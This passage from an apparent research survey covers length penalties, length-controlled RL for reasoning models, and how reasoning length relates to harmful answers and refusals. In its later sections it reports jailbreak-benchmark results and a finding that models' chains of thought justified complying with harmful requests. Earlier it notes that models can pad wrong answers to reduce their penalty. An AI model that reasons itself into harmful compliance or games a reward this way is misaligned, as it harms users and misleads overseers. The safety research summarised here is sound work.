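A reward can also limit growth in length without favoring the shortest answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models that already wrote long chains of thought, using a reward based only on correctness and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The chains grew until many hit the limit, and accuracy then collapsed.

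Their solution, the cosine reward, depends on both correctness and length. Among correct answers, shorter ones earn more. Among wrong answers, longer ones lose less, which encourages the model to keep thinking when it is likely to be wrong. A response that hits the limit receives a separate penalty. Between a length of zero and the limit, the reward follows half a cosine wave:

reward = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)).

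Correct and wrong answers have different values of r_start and r_end. For example, the reward for a correct answer could fall from 1 to 0.5 as length increases, while the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to −0.5. Halfway to the limit, the rewards would be 0.75 and −0.75.

With this reward, the length and training accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became much more stable. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained for 80 steps, averaged 46.9% on four tests, compared with 45.1% under the ordinary reward. However, a model could reduce its loss on a wrong answer by padding it. The researchers also tested a version with a penalty for repetition.

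The same formula can lengthen reasoning. When Yang and colleagues made the reward for correct answers increase with length, chains of thought grew extremely fast. Chains also grew longer when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the reward for a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as a kind of learned risk aversion, in which the model needs to be more confident before it stops and answers. Safety researchers could use a reward like this to help produce a lightly trained model that reasons for a long time, which a length penalty alone cannot do, though some of the extra reasoning might be padding.

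### How normalization distorts a penalty

GRPO normalizes advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can make a mild length penalty very strong. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct, four of them one standard deviation shorter than average and four one standard deviation longer. The table shows the result under Arora and Zanette's formula.

| α | Reward, short | Reward, long | Advantages after subtracting the average | Advantages after also dividing by the SD |
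|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.892 | 0.708 | +0.092 and −0.092 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.04 | 0.989 | 0.971 | +0.009 and −0.009 | +1 and −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out α, so reducing α by a factor of ten does not weaken the penalty on this question. The advantages are as large as those in an ordinary group with four correct and four wrong answers, so training pushes the model toward shorter answers here as strongly as it would normally push it toward correct ones.

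Arora and Zanette make the same point for rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer's normalized advantage is then √3 (about 1.73) for any α. When they normalized the advantages in an experiment, response length and accuracy both fell sharply. They therefore subtract the average of the other rollouts' rewards from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The safety experiment in *side effects of length penalty in rl* uses the same formula and also skips the division.

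This may explain why increasing α eightfold hardly changed the length in the LASER study's runs with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which averaged 2,798 tokens at α = 0.05 and 2,629 at α = 0.4. The study generally used GRPO. If these runs also normalized the advantages, α would have had little influence, and the comparison would be unfair to the original method.

Subtracting the average causes a different problem, because a correct answer can get a negative advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn 0.8 on average, while the incorrect one earns 0. The group's average is 0.75, so a long correct answer that earns 0.708 falls below it. Training makes that answer less likely, including the sound steps in it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that negative advantages for correct answers may be unavoidable when nearly every response in a group is correct,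 since the advantages must sum to zero.

A stronger penalty gives long correct answers a negative advantage at lower success rates. If a long correct answer earned 0.5 and the average correct answer 0.75, the long one would have a negative advantage whenever more than two-thirds of the group was correct. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) encountered this same threshold while training Metis-1.6, a family of small language models, and fixed the problem with one line of code that limits the length reward.

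Peng and colleagues identify another distortion, which affects questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, each with 4,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. Each correct answer earns 0.6 and the group's average is 0.15, so the advantage is 0.45. Without the penalty it would be 0.75. The correct answers lose 40% of their advantage although they are equally long, because the wrong answers they are compared with carry no length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the loss in this example, since the penalty shrinks the standard deviation by the same 40%. The distortion is therefore mainly a problem for methods that skip this division. However, dividing can exaggerate small differences in length.

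Peng and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating separate advantages for correctness and length, and comparing only correct answers when calculating the length advantage. Their method scored 68.5% on average with 4,908 tokens, while training without a penalty scored 68.1% with 6,061 tokens.

Normalization does not always lower accuracy. Leash divides by the standard deviation, and its smaller model's accuracy stayed roughly level. In *ExpThink*, dividing by the standard deviation instead of by the number of correct answers left accuracy similar but made responses 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a hard cap lowers accuracy because of poor optimization, not because the penalty is simple. Their recipe includes normalizing rewards across a whole batch of questions, which avoids magnifying small differences within a group whose rewards are nearly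 equal. They report responses more than 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

The problem is worse for rewards with many possible values, such as a grader's score for an essay's quality. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied the same length adjustment to the same stored responses using graded scores and then using those scores converted to pass or fail. The adjustment reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with graded scores but only 0.30% with pass or fail. Graded scores for responses to the same prompt are often close together, so a small adjustment can change which ones are above average. Training for harmlessness often uses graded scores too, so a length penalty there could discourage a response the grader considered safer than average.

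Weng and colleagues' alternative calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus to short responses that are already above average. It produced responses about 30% shorter than those from training on quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the gain in quality. Two methods that put length into the reward kept 68% to 76%.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

To find out how length affects accuracy, researchers need many models that differ mainly in the penalty. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained such a set from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They compared two ordinary training objectives with three ways of discouraging length, each at several strengths. The three were a linear penalty that is stronger on easy questions, Arora and Zanette's penalty, and DRPO, which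 gives short correct answers more weight but never discourages a correct answer. They trained the smallest model with all five methods on mathematics, and the other two with one ordinary objective and the linear penalty. All runs for a given starting model and type of task had the same number of steps.

Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The smallest model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics tests and on two programming tests.

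The pattern has exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized version. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, both Qwen3 models kept getting more accurate as length increased, one rising from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length may have been longer than any these runs produced.

Very short and very long responses failed in different ways. The researchers sampled 16 or 64 responses to each question and found the most common answer. "Mode leakage" is the share of responses that differ from that answer, so if 10 of 16 responses agree on it, leakage is 6/16, or 37.5%. Models with very short responses often had high leakage, and their most common answer was also wrong more often. For models with very long responses, the most common answer was right on more questions than for any other models, but individual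 responses differed from it more often.

The models trained to reason for longest had less bias (consistent error) and more variance (inconsistent error). A user who takes a majority vote over many responses could therefore prefer a model that scores worse on single responses. The result also differs from the reasoning-budget experiments, where larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. Length acquired in training may affect consistency differently from length added by a setting, although the two studies also used different models and measures.

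Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations using the smallest model. The heavily penalized models had processed fewer tokens in training because their responses were shorter, but comparing the models after equal computing time (576 hours of GPU use) gave the same pattern. The decline at long lengths also remained when they raised the limit on test responses from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

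The best evidence that length itself matters is that models trained with different methods all lost accuracy when their responses became too short. This happened even with DRPO, which can't give a correct answer a negative signal, so faulty advantages can't be the only reason that strong penalties reduce accuracy.

### What else a penalty changes

A model can shorten its reasoning by phrasing the same steps more briefly or by leaving steps out. To examine this, Liu, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label the reasoning behaviors in a model's responses to AIME 2024 problems at several points during its training with a version of LASER. Backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach for another, fell from over 30% of the labeled behaviors to just above 10%. The shares of verification and listing possible cases stayed about the same, and the share of setting intermediate goals rose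 slightly.

The penalized model's reasoning was therefore shorter and also used a different mix of methods. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that training removed unnecessary backtracking and preserved the core of the reasoning. However, their figures are shares, and a share can stay the same while the count drops sharply. If a response went from 40 labeled behaviors to 15 and verification stayed at 20%, the number of checks would fall from eight to three.

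Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. In Li and colleagues' study of Leash, the count of rethinking words fell from 9.38 to 3.69 as responses shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Assuming these are averages per response, the rate was 0.56 per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.60 afterwards, so these words became no rarer relative to length. Planning words, such as "first" and "step", fell from 1.8 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. In the LASER study, reflection words became less common per token, then partly recovered. Neither study tracked a run without length pressure, so some of these changes could come from reinforcement learning in general.

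A penalty also changes which questions the model learns from. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from a question that the model always answers correctly, but with a length penalty the same question produces nonzero advantages whenever the correct answers differ in length. The penalized model may therefore train on many easy questions that the unpenalized model effectively skips, even though both receive the same data.

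The strongest comparison keeps the starting model, data, algorithm and number of steps the same and changes only the penalty. Even small differences in the setup can matter. In preliminary runs by Nohara and colleagues, changing the batch sizes was enough to make responses shrink instead of grow. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts shoppers' searches. Training this model with the complete reward, rather than on quality alone, cut median reasoning from 62 tokens to 14 and raised quality from 73.2% to 78.6%. But the complete reward included several other mechanisms besides the length term, so the gain is not evidence that shorter reasoning improved the predictions.

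Comparing runs with and without a length penalty at equal RL steps can separate the effect of reasoning length from that of RL compute, but it does not hold the rest of the policy fixed. If the penalized model gives more harmful answers, it may have had too little room to think, or it may have stopped reconsidering its first plan. Researchers can test both models at several effort settings, and they can also compare models trained with different penalties that reach the same average length. If those models behave alike, length is the more likely cause, but if they behave differently, something else in the training must explain at least part of the effect.

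## Training for a requested or adaptive length

A length penalty gives a model one typical reasoning length, so comparing four lengths takes four training runs. Length-conditioned training needs only one run because each prompt includes a target number of tokens, and the reward depends partly on how close the response comes to it. Researchers can then get short or long reasoning from the same weights by changing the target.

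Without such training, a stated token limit has little effect on length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school math problems with a stated limit of 256, and 735 with a limit of 1,024, so quadrupling the limit raised the length by only 70%. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5-4B that it had a budget of about 4,000 reasoning tokens. Its average response to AIME problems fell from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, which was still almost six times the budget.

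### A reward for matching the number

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, introduced a method called Length Controlled Policy Optimization. They added a sentence such as "Think for 2000 tokens." to each training question, with a random number between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first model, L1-Exact, is

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |target − L|,

where "correct" is again 1 or 0 and L is the length of the whole response in tokens. A second model, L1-Max, learned to treat the number as an upper limit. Its reward is

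reward = correct × clip(0.0003 × (target − L) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where the clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table shows both rewards for a target of 2,000 tokens.

| Response | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |

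The exact reward penalizes a response that is 1,000 tokens too short as much as one that is 1,000 tokens too long, and it applies this penalty to wrong answers as well as right ones. Unlike an ordinary length penalty, it does not encourage the model to give up early, because stopping well short of the target also lowers the reward. The model can learn to control length even from a question it always gets wrong, because its rollouts receive different rewards if they miss the target by different amounts.

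Under L1-Max's reward, a correct answer scores higher the shorter it is, until it is about 1,667 tokens below the limit. At 1,667 tokens above the limit, it scores no higher than a wrong answer. The reward therefore penalizes length, and L1-Max uses fewer tokens on easier problems even when the stated limit is the same.

Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same 40,000 mathematics problems, with a limit of 24,000 tokens. They trained L1-Exact for 700 steps, then continued for another 120 to produce L1-Max. To save computation, they limited the context to about 4,000 tokens during training and 8,000 during testing.

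### How closely L1 follows the request

On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. This figure understates the error on individual responses, because those that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the longer lengths.

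Control over length was looser on subjects outside the training data. The average error was 21% on science and law-school admission questions and 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Errors on MMLU were largest when long reasoning was requested, which its questions rarely need. Control could be just as loose on harmful requests, which are also far from mathematics and may need little thought, so safety researchers should measure the actual lengths. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) built on *L1*'s method by retraining L1-Exact on safety data with requested lengths.

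Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of reasoning length. With a request for 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact scored 10.2% on AIME 2024 and 12.3% on AIME 2025. With longer reasoning, it scored 24.8% and 22.5%. To measure how length control affected accuracy, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a copy of the starting model under the same 4,000-token limit but without length requests. L1-Exact averaged about 1% below this copy on four mathematics tests, but the gap was wider on AIME 2024, where the copy scored 32.1%.

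Length control also lets researchers estimate how much training raises scores at equal length. L1-Exact averaged 41.2% on the four tests with about 755 tokens per response. A Qwen model of the same size that had not learned long reasoning averaged 41.0% with almost the same number of tokens. By this comparison, all the training between the two models added almost nothing at that length. But L1-Max averaged 46.2% with 720 tokens, which suggests a gain of about 5 points. The estimated gain can therefore depend on how researchers trained the length control.

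### Forced stopping and the effect of a training cap

Researchers can also control length without training. In a method called budget forcing, software cuts the reasoning off at a limit and makes the model answer, or adds the word "Wait" if the model would otherwise stop too soon. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same starting model with budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to L1 fitting its reasoning into the limit, whereas forced stopping often interrupts a calculation.

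Part of L1's advantage may come from the 4,000-token training limit. The model in the budget-forcing test had trained with room for 24,000 tokens, so its training had never required it to finish quickly. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that a cap can have a large effect even when the prompt doesn't mention length. They trained Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and at that limit its accuracy on AIME problems was 34.8 points higher than the original model's. A fairer comparison would have applied budget forcing to the copy of L1's starting model that had trained under the 4,000-token limit.

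Despite this gain, with room for 65,536 tokens the capped model was 30.2 points less accurate than the original. It averaged about 5,000 tokens per response, compared with 27,300 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues then removed the capped model's answers, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times per response. This added about 2,600 tokens on AIME but did not improve accuracy, so the model had lost some of its ability to use extra reasoning as well as its tendency to produce it.

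Changing the training algorithm to Dr. GRPO made little difference, but how unfinished attempts were handled made a large difference. The researchers trained two copies of the model to imitate its own correct answers, all with less than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. One copy learned from responses that had ended naturally, and the other learned from longer attempts that software had cut off before forcing an answer. With room for 65,536 tokens, the first copy was 4.3 points more accurate than the original model, and the second was 38.4 points less accurate. Examples of interrupted reasoning can therefore teach a model to stop too early, although short examples are not harmful in themselves.

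L1's starting model averaged 9,430 tokens on AIME 2024 in Wu and colleagues' tests, more than twice the largest target in L1's training, so L1's results cover only the short end of the range of reasoning lengths. Researchers studying how behavior changes at 10,000 or 20,000 tokens need a training cap well above the longest length they plan to request.

### Length requests in larger models

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes how the Korean company NAVER Cloud used L1's two rewards in a much larger model. After ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the company trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact reward, to teach it to control length, and then for about 100 steps with the maximum reward, to shorten its reasoning where possible.

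NAVER's prompts gave the model one of five limits, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, each double the one before. NAVER used a few fixed limits so that the model would learn faster. The longest is four times L1's, but five fixed values are less useful for research than a continuous range because the model could learn a separate behavior for each, much as it might for low, medium and high effort. NAVER later trained the model on human preferences, mixed with additional problems with checkable answers. This could have weakened its control over length, so a researcher would need to test the final model rather than rely on results from the length-control stage.

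Developers of newer models have built length into training through a numerical effort setting. Reflection AI trained Beam with a linear length penalty and an effort value that sets the token budget for each rollout. A rollout that uses up its budget receives no reward for correctness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a method with no hard budget, in which lower effort increases the penalty per token, up to a maximum deduction. Under a simplified model of the reward, the best length increases linearly with effort. DeepSeek does not expect measured lengths to match this prediction exactly, partly because the effort instruction "can directly change the reasoning strategy". That possibility is also the main concern about using effort settings to measure the effect of length.

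### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Adaptive-length training teaches the model to judge from the question how much reasoning it needs, without a requested length in the prompt. It does this with a reward that discourages long reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. Developers can estimate a question's difficulty from the share of correct rollouts in a group.

In *Think When You Need*, Yang, Lin and Yu (2025) compare every pair of rollouts for the same question. If only one is correct, it gains 5 points and the other loses 5. If both are correct, the shorter one gains 1 point and the longer one loses 1. If both are wrong, neither gains or loses points. A rollout's reward is the sum of its points from all its comparisons.

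Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct on an easy question. The longest correct answer gains 5 points against the wrong answer and loses 1 to each of the six other correct answers, for a total of −1. The shortest gains 5 points against the wrong answer and 1 against each of the other correct answers, for a total of 11. On a hard question with only two correct rollouts, each gains 30 points against the six wrong answers. The longer one then loses a point and the shorter one gains a point, giving totals of 29 and 31. The spread between correct answers is 12 points on the easy question and 2 on the hard one. In the actual runs, the software also compared each rollout with one invented wrong answer and one invented correct answer of maximum length, but this doesn't change the spreads.

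Only the order of the lengths matters, so a correct answer that is one token shorter than another gains as much as one that is 5,000 tokens shorter. If only one rollout is correct, these comparisons put no pressure on its length.

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, use the success rate more directly. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model with a cap of 16,000 tokens and a penalty that starts at 14,000. For a correct answer within the cap, the reward is

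reward = 1 − s × max(0, L − 14,000) / 2,000,

where s is the share of the eight rollouts that are correct. Wrong answers receive the full penalty, as if s were 1, and so does any response that reaches the cap without finishing. The table applies both methods to the same two questions.

| Response | Easy question, 7 of 8 correct | Hard question, 2 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward, shortest correct answer | 11 | 31 |
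| Pairwise reward, longest correct answer | −1 | 29 |
| Pairwise reward, wrong answer | −35 | −10 |
| Apriel reward, correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Apriel reward, correct, 15,000 tokens | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Apriel reward, wrong, 15,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The pairwise reward favors the shorter of two correct answers at any length, so it can shorten a 600-token answer to 500. By contrast, the Apriel penalty has no direct effect on responses under 14,000 tokens.

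### Token savings and accuracy

Yang, Lin and Yu compared their pairwise reward with an ordinary one on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a cap of about 8,000 tokens. Across five mathematics tests, the average response fell from 4,137 tokens to 2,879, while accuracy was 49.4% with the ordinary reward and 49.8% with the pairwise one. They trained each version only once, so the small difference in accuracy means little, but the reduction in tokens is much larger and appeared on every test.

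Responses became 42% shorter on MATH-500 and 23% shorter on AIME 2024, which is much harder. Yang, Lin and Yu take this as evidence that the model learned to think when it needed to. But AIME responses were shortened by more tokens, 1,378 compared with 1,087 on MATH-500. The clearest sign of adaptation is that AIME responses were 2.3 times as long as MATH-500 responses under the ordinary reward and 3.1 times as long under the pairwise reward.

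The method also works on open-ended instructions, where another model judges which of two responses is better. With a stronger reward for brevity, the chain of thought shrank to almost nothing, but the judge still rated the responses about as highly as those from ordinary training, or somewhat higher for the larger of two models. An adaptive reward can therefore remove nearly all visible reasoning from tasks where it doesn't improve the judge's ratings.

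Pardinas and colleagues ran a more controlled test of adaptation. They trained one model with the penalty described above and another with the full penalty at every success rate, using the same starting model, data and algorithm.

| Test | Starting model | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
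| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

The difficulty-aware penalty gave higher accuracy on all four tests and slightly longer responses. The biggest gain was 6.6 points, on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, although the researchers averaged results from two training runs.

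The fixed-penalty model's responses were even shorter, so most of the token savings did not come from adapting to difficulty. The penalty may not explain much of the savings either, because responses to GPQA questions averaged 10,500 tokens before training, well below the length at which the penalty starts. The 16,000-token cap and the training algorithm, GSPO, may have contributed more. In the earlier vision-language experiment, GSPO made responses shorter than GRPO did. A run without any penalty would help separate these causes.

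Pardinas and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them, to see where the extra tokens went. On the six hardest, the difficulty-aware model's correct answers were longer than the fixed-penalty model's (23,300 tokens against 21,800), and its accuracy was higher (22% against 10%). On the 19 easiest, its correct answers were slightly shorter, and its accuracy was slightly lower (94% against 96%). A difficulty-aware penalty should produce these changes in length, but the changes in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the fixed-penalty model may have failed some of the hardest problems through bad luck. A second model would tend to do better on those problems even if it had no real advantage.

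Adapting to difficulty can save fewer tokens than applying the same penalty to every problem. *The Halt Vector* (2026) compared a single length penalty with separate budgets for each problem, based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. On a set of competition problems, the single penalty cut thinking tokens by 5.9%, while the best set of separate budgets cut them by 4.5%. Accuracy was higher with the separate budgets, at 83.0% against 80.3%.

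### Using these models to study behavior

With a length-conditioned model, researchers can choose the requested length at random for every question. Hard questions then get short requests as often as easy ones, which removes the main confounder, difficulty, from comparisons of short and long responses. L1-Max is more accurate than L1-Exact but less suitable for this purpose, because it uses fewer tokens on easy questions and so restores part of the link between length and difficulty. The request may also affect responses in ways other than changing their length. These side effects bias the estimated effect per token less when the request changes the length by more tokens, because the estimate divides them by that change.

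L1's method of reasoning changes with the requested length. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common, relative to length, in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. Words that introduce conclusions were 2 to 10 times as common, while most words associated with exploring alternatives became rarer. Some of this change occurs because longer reasoning gives the model room to check its work. The change would bias an estimate of the effect of length only if the number in the prompt triggered a habit that the extra room did not.

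Researchers could look for such habits by comparing responses with the same actual length but different requested lengths. For example, some requests for 2,000 tokens and some for 2,400 might both produce responses of 2,200. If the model behaves differently in the two groups, the requested length may itself be affecting behavior. The test is imperfect because a response may overshoot its target when the reasoning runs into difficulty and fall short when it goes smoothly.

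Length training also changes the weights. To compare an early checkpoint with a late one at equal lengths, researchers would have to give both the same length training, and 700 steps of it could erase some of the differences they want to study. They can check for this by asking each retrained model for the length it produced before the training and comparing its answers with the earlier ones. If a checkpoint gave harmful answers to 12% of requests before length training and 9% afterwards at the same length, the training probably caused the 3-point drop.

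Adaptive models can widen the existing gap in length between answers to hard and easy questions. In the Apriel experiment, correct answers to the hardest AIME problems were 3.5 times as long as those to the easiest under the fixed penalty, and 4.0 times as long under the difficulty-aware penalty.

A stronger link between reasoning length and difficulty can make length look more harmful or more helpful than it is. In the earlier example, length had no effect on safety. Short responses were unsafe 4% of the time and long ones 10% only because 80% of straightforward requests got short reasoning and 80% of tricky ones got long reasoning. If adaptive training raised both shares to 95%, short responses would be unsafe 2.5% of the time and long ones 11.5%. Length would still have no effect, but the gap would grow from 6 to 9 percentage points.

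Comparing responses to the same question would correct this, but adaptive training leaves less variation in length to compare. In the example, only 5% of responses to a tricky request would be short, so 100 samples would yield about five short ones. Adjusting for difficulty across questions is also risky, because length does not always increase with difficulty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) found that responses to problems the models never solved were much shorter than responses to problems they solved about 20% of the time. The paper attributes this to the models being overconfident on problems beyond their ability.

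The effect of an adaptive reward is easier to establish than the effect of length within an adaptive model. Researchers can train one copy of a model with an adaptive penalty and another with a fixed one, as Pardinas and colleagues did, then compare a safety behavior separately on easy and hard requests. If the behavior changed in one direction where reasoning grew longer and in the other where it grew shorter, length would be a plausible cause. Token counts alone would not show whether the model dropped steps or shortened them. A 512-token response from L1 may leave out checks that a longer one would include. Much of Apriel-Reasoner's reduction in length came from stating each step more briefly. On AIME, its chains of thought had about as many steps as the starting model's, but in correct responses each step took roughly 35% fewer tokens.

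## Harmful answers and refusals

Reasoning models often answer harmful requests more readily than the ordinary models they are based on. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning refuse harmful requests less often than their predecessors. These models also write far more before they answer, so either the training or the extra thinking could be responsible.

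### Safety under different thinking modes

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject test and 250 WildJailbreak prompts written to trick models into complying. The classifier Llama-Guard labeled the responses safe or unsafe. In a trial, it agreed with human labels on 88% of 272 responses. Unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, and some were extremely long.

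This pattern does not show that length causes harm. The decision to comply may produce the length, since a set of harmful instructions takes much longer than a refusal, which may take only a sentence or two. The comparison also pools different requests without controlling for their difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues also compared R1-70B, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model DeepSeek built it from. GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of responses, rating Llama's safer in 45.7% and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%. DeepSeek had trained R1-70B to imitate long reasoning examples, so the two models differ in both training and reasoning length.

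The researchers took six models of this kind and varied only their chains of thought, leaving their weights unchanged. The chain of thought was empty in ZeroThink mode and a single sentence about answering without much thought in LessThink. In MoreThink, software kept the model reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of safe responses on StrongReject for four of the models.

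| Model | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Every mode made the models safer than normal thinking did. Safety rose both with less reasoning (ZeroThink) and with more (MoreThink), which is evidence against the idea that each extra token of reasoning consistently adds either danger or protection.

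Part of ZeroThink's advantage comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the chain of thought together with the answer, and ZeroThink's empty chain contains nothing unsafe. On StrongReject, 22.4% of the R1 models' normal responses combined an unsafe chain of thought with a safe answer. Even when the answers were judged alone, only 63.5% of the normal ones were safe, so most of ZeroThink's advantage remains.

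The answers usually matched the reasoning in safety. They were unsafe 61% of the time after an unsafe chain of thought and 4% of the time after a safe one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model with no chain of thought relies on basic safety habits, while a model that has to keep thinking can reconsider. MoreThink can also insert words such as "Wait", which may prompt the model to reconsider regardless of length. On WildJailbreak, MoreThink raised R1-7B's share of safe responses only from 49.6% to 52.0%.

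### Training on reasoning examples

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a large drop in safety after reasoning training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions. The share rose to 60.4% for s1.1-32B and 29.5% for LIMO, two reasoning models built from the Qwen model, so the damage depends heavily on the training examples.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 50.7%. Huang and colleagues compare it with the same starting model, which scored 16.7%, but Jiang and colleagues list its starting model as Qwen2.5-32B without instruction tuning. This increase is therefore unreliable.

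All these reasoning models learned through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written examples. The results show that training can make a model less safe, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning. The comparisons also did not match reasoning lengths, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm came from longer reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1, which did go through large-scale RL, gave safe responses to 84.7% of the StrongReject requests, far more than the smaller models trained on its outputs. But DeepSeek also trained it with a later stage of RL aimed partly at harmlessness, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of RL on reasoning tasks alone.

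Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, then compared it with s1.1-32B and another model, both of which had supervised training on worked examples. Harmfulness rose with supervised training but stayed about the same with RL. However, the training data also differed. Grade-school problems need little reasoning, so the RL-trained model may have remained safer partly because it did not learn to write such long chains of thought.

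Cho and colleagues offer a theory of why RL might preserve safety. They treat each response as following one of several possible paths, and assume that training changes how often the model takes a path but not how safe or successful that path is. If path r has success rate g(r), safety rate s(r) and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the path's original probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The safety rate then changes by

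Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average use the original probabilities. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Length could break this independence. Suppose half of the model's responses are long and half are short. The long ones succeed 90% of the time and are safe 80% of the time, while the short ones succeed 50% of the time and are safe 90% of the time. With β = 0.2, training would raise the share of long responses to 88%, and overall safety would fall from 85% to about 81%. The length-mix part would account for the whole drop, because neither kind of response would have become less safe.

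The theory also treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that rewards for math problems will not change how the model answers harmful requests. In a real model, the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, and training on hard problems can lengthen responses to easy ones. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar spillover from harmless reasoning training. Models became more compliant with harmful requests, and their chains of thought justified treating those requests as less harmful. A small amount of training on safety reasoning greatly reduced the problem.

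### Short and long safety examples

If safety depended mainly on long deliberation, long safety examples should work much better than short ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by fine-tuning four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, together with 100 harmless requests. The kinds of examples they compared included:

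- default long reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote without special instructions
- improved long reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote under instructions to look for harm and refuse firmly
- short reasoning from GPT-4o
- template reasoning from GPT-4o, which checks the request against eight categories of harm
- a fixed refusal with no reasoning

The researchers then asked 50 harmful questions, both directly and with two methods designed to overcome refusals. The table shows the results averaged across the four models.

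| Training examples | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Math and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Default long reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| Improved long reasoning | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Template reasoning | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Refusal without reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

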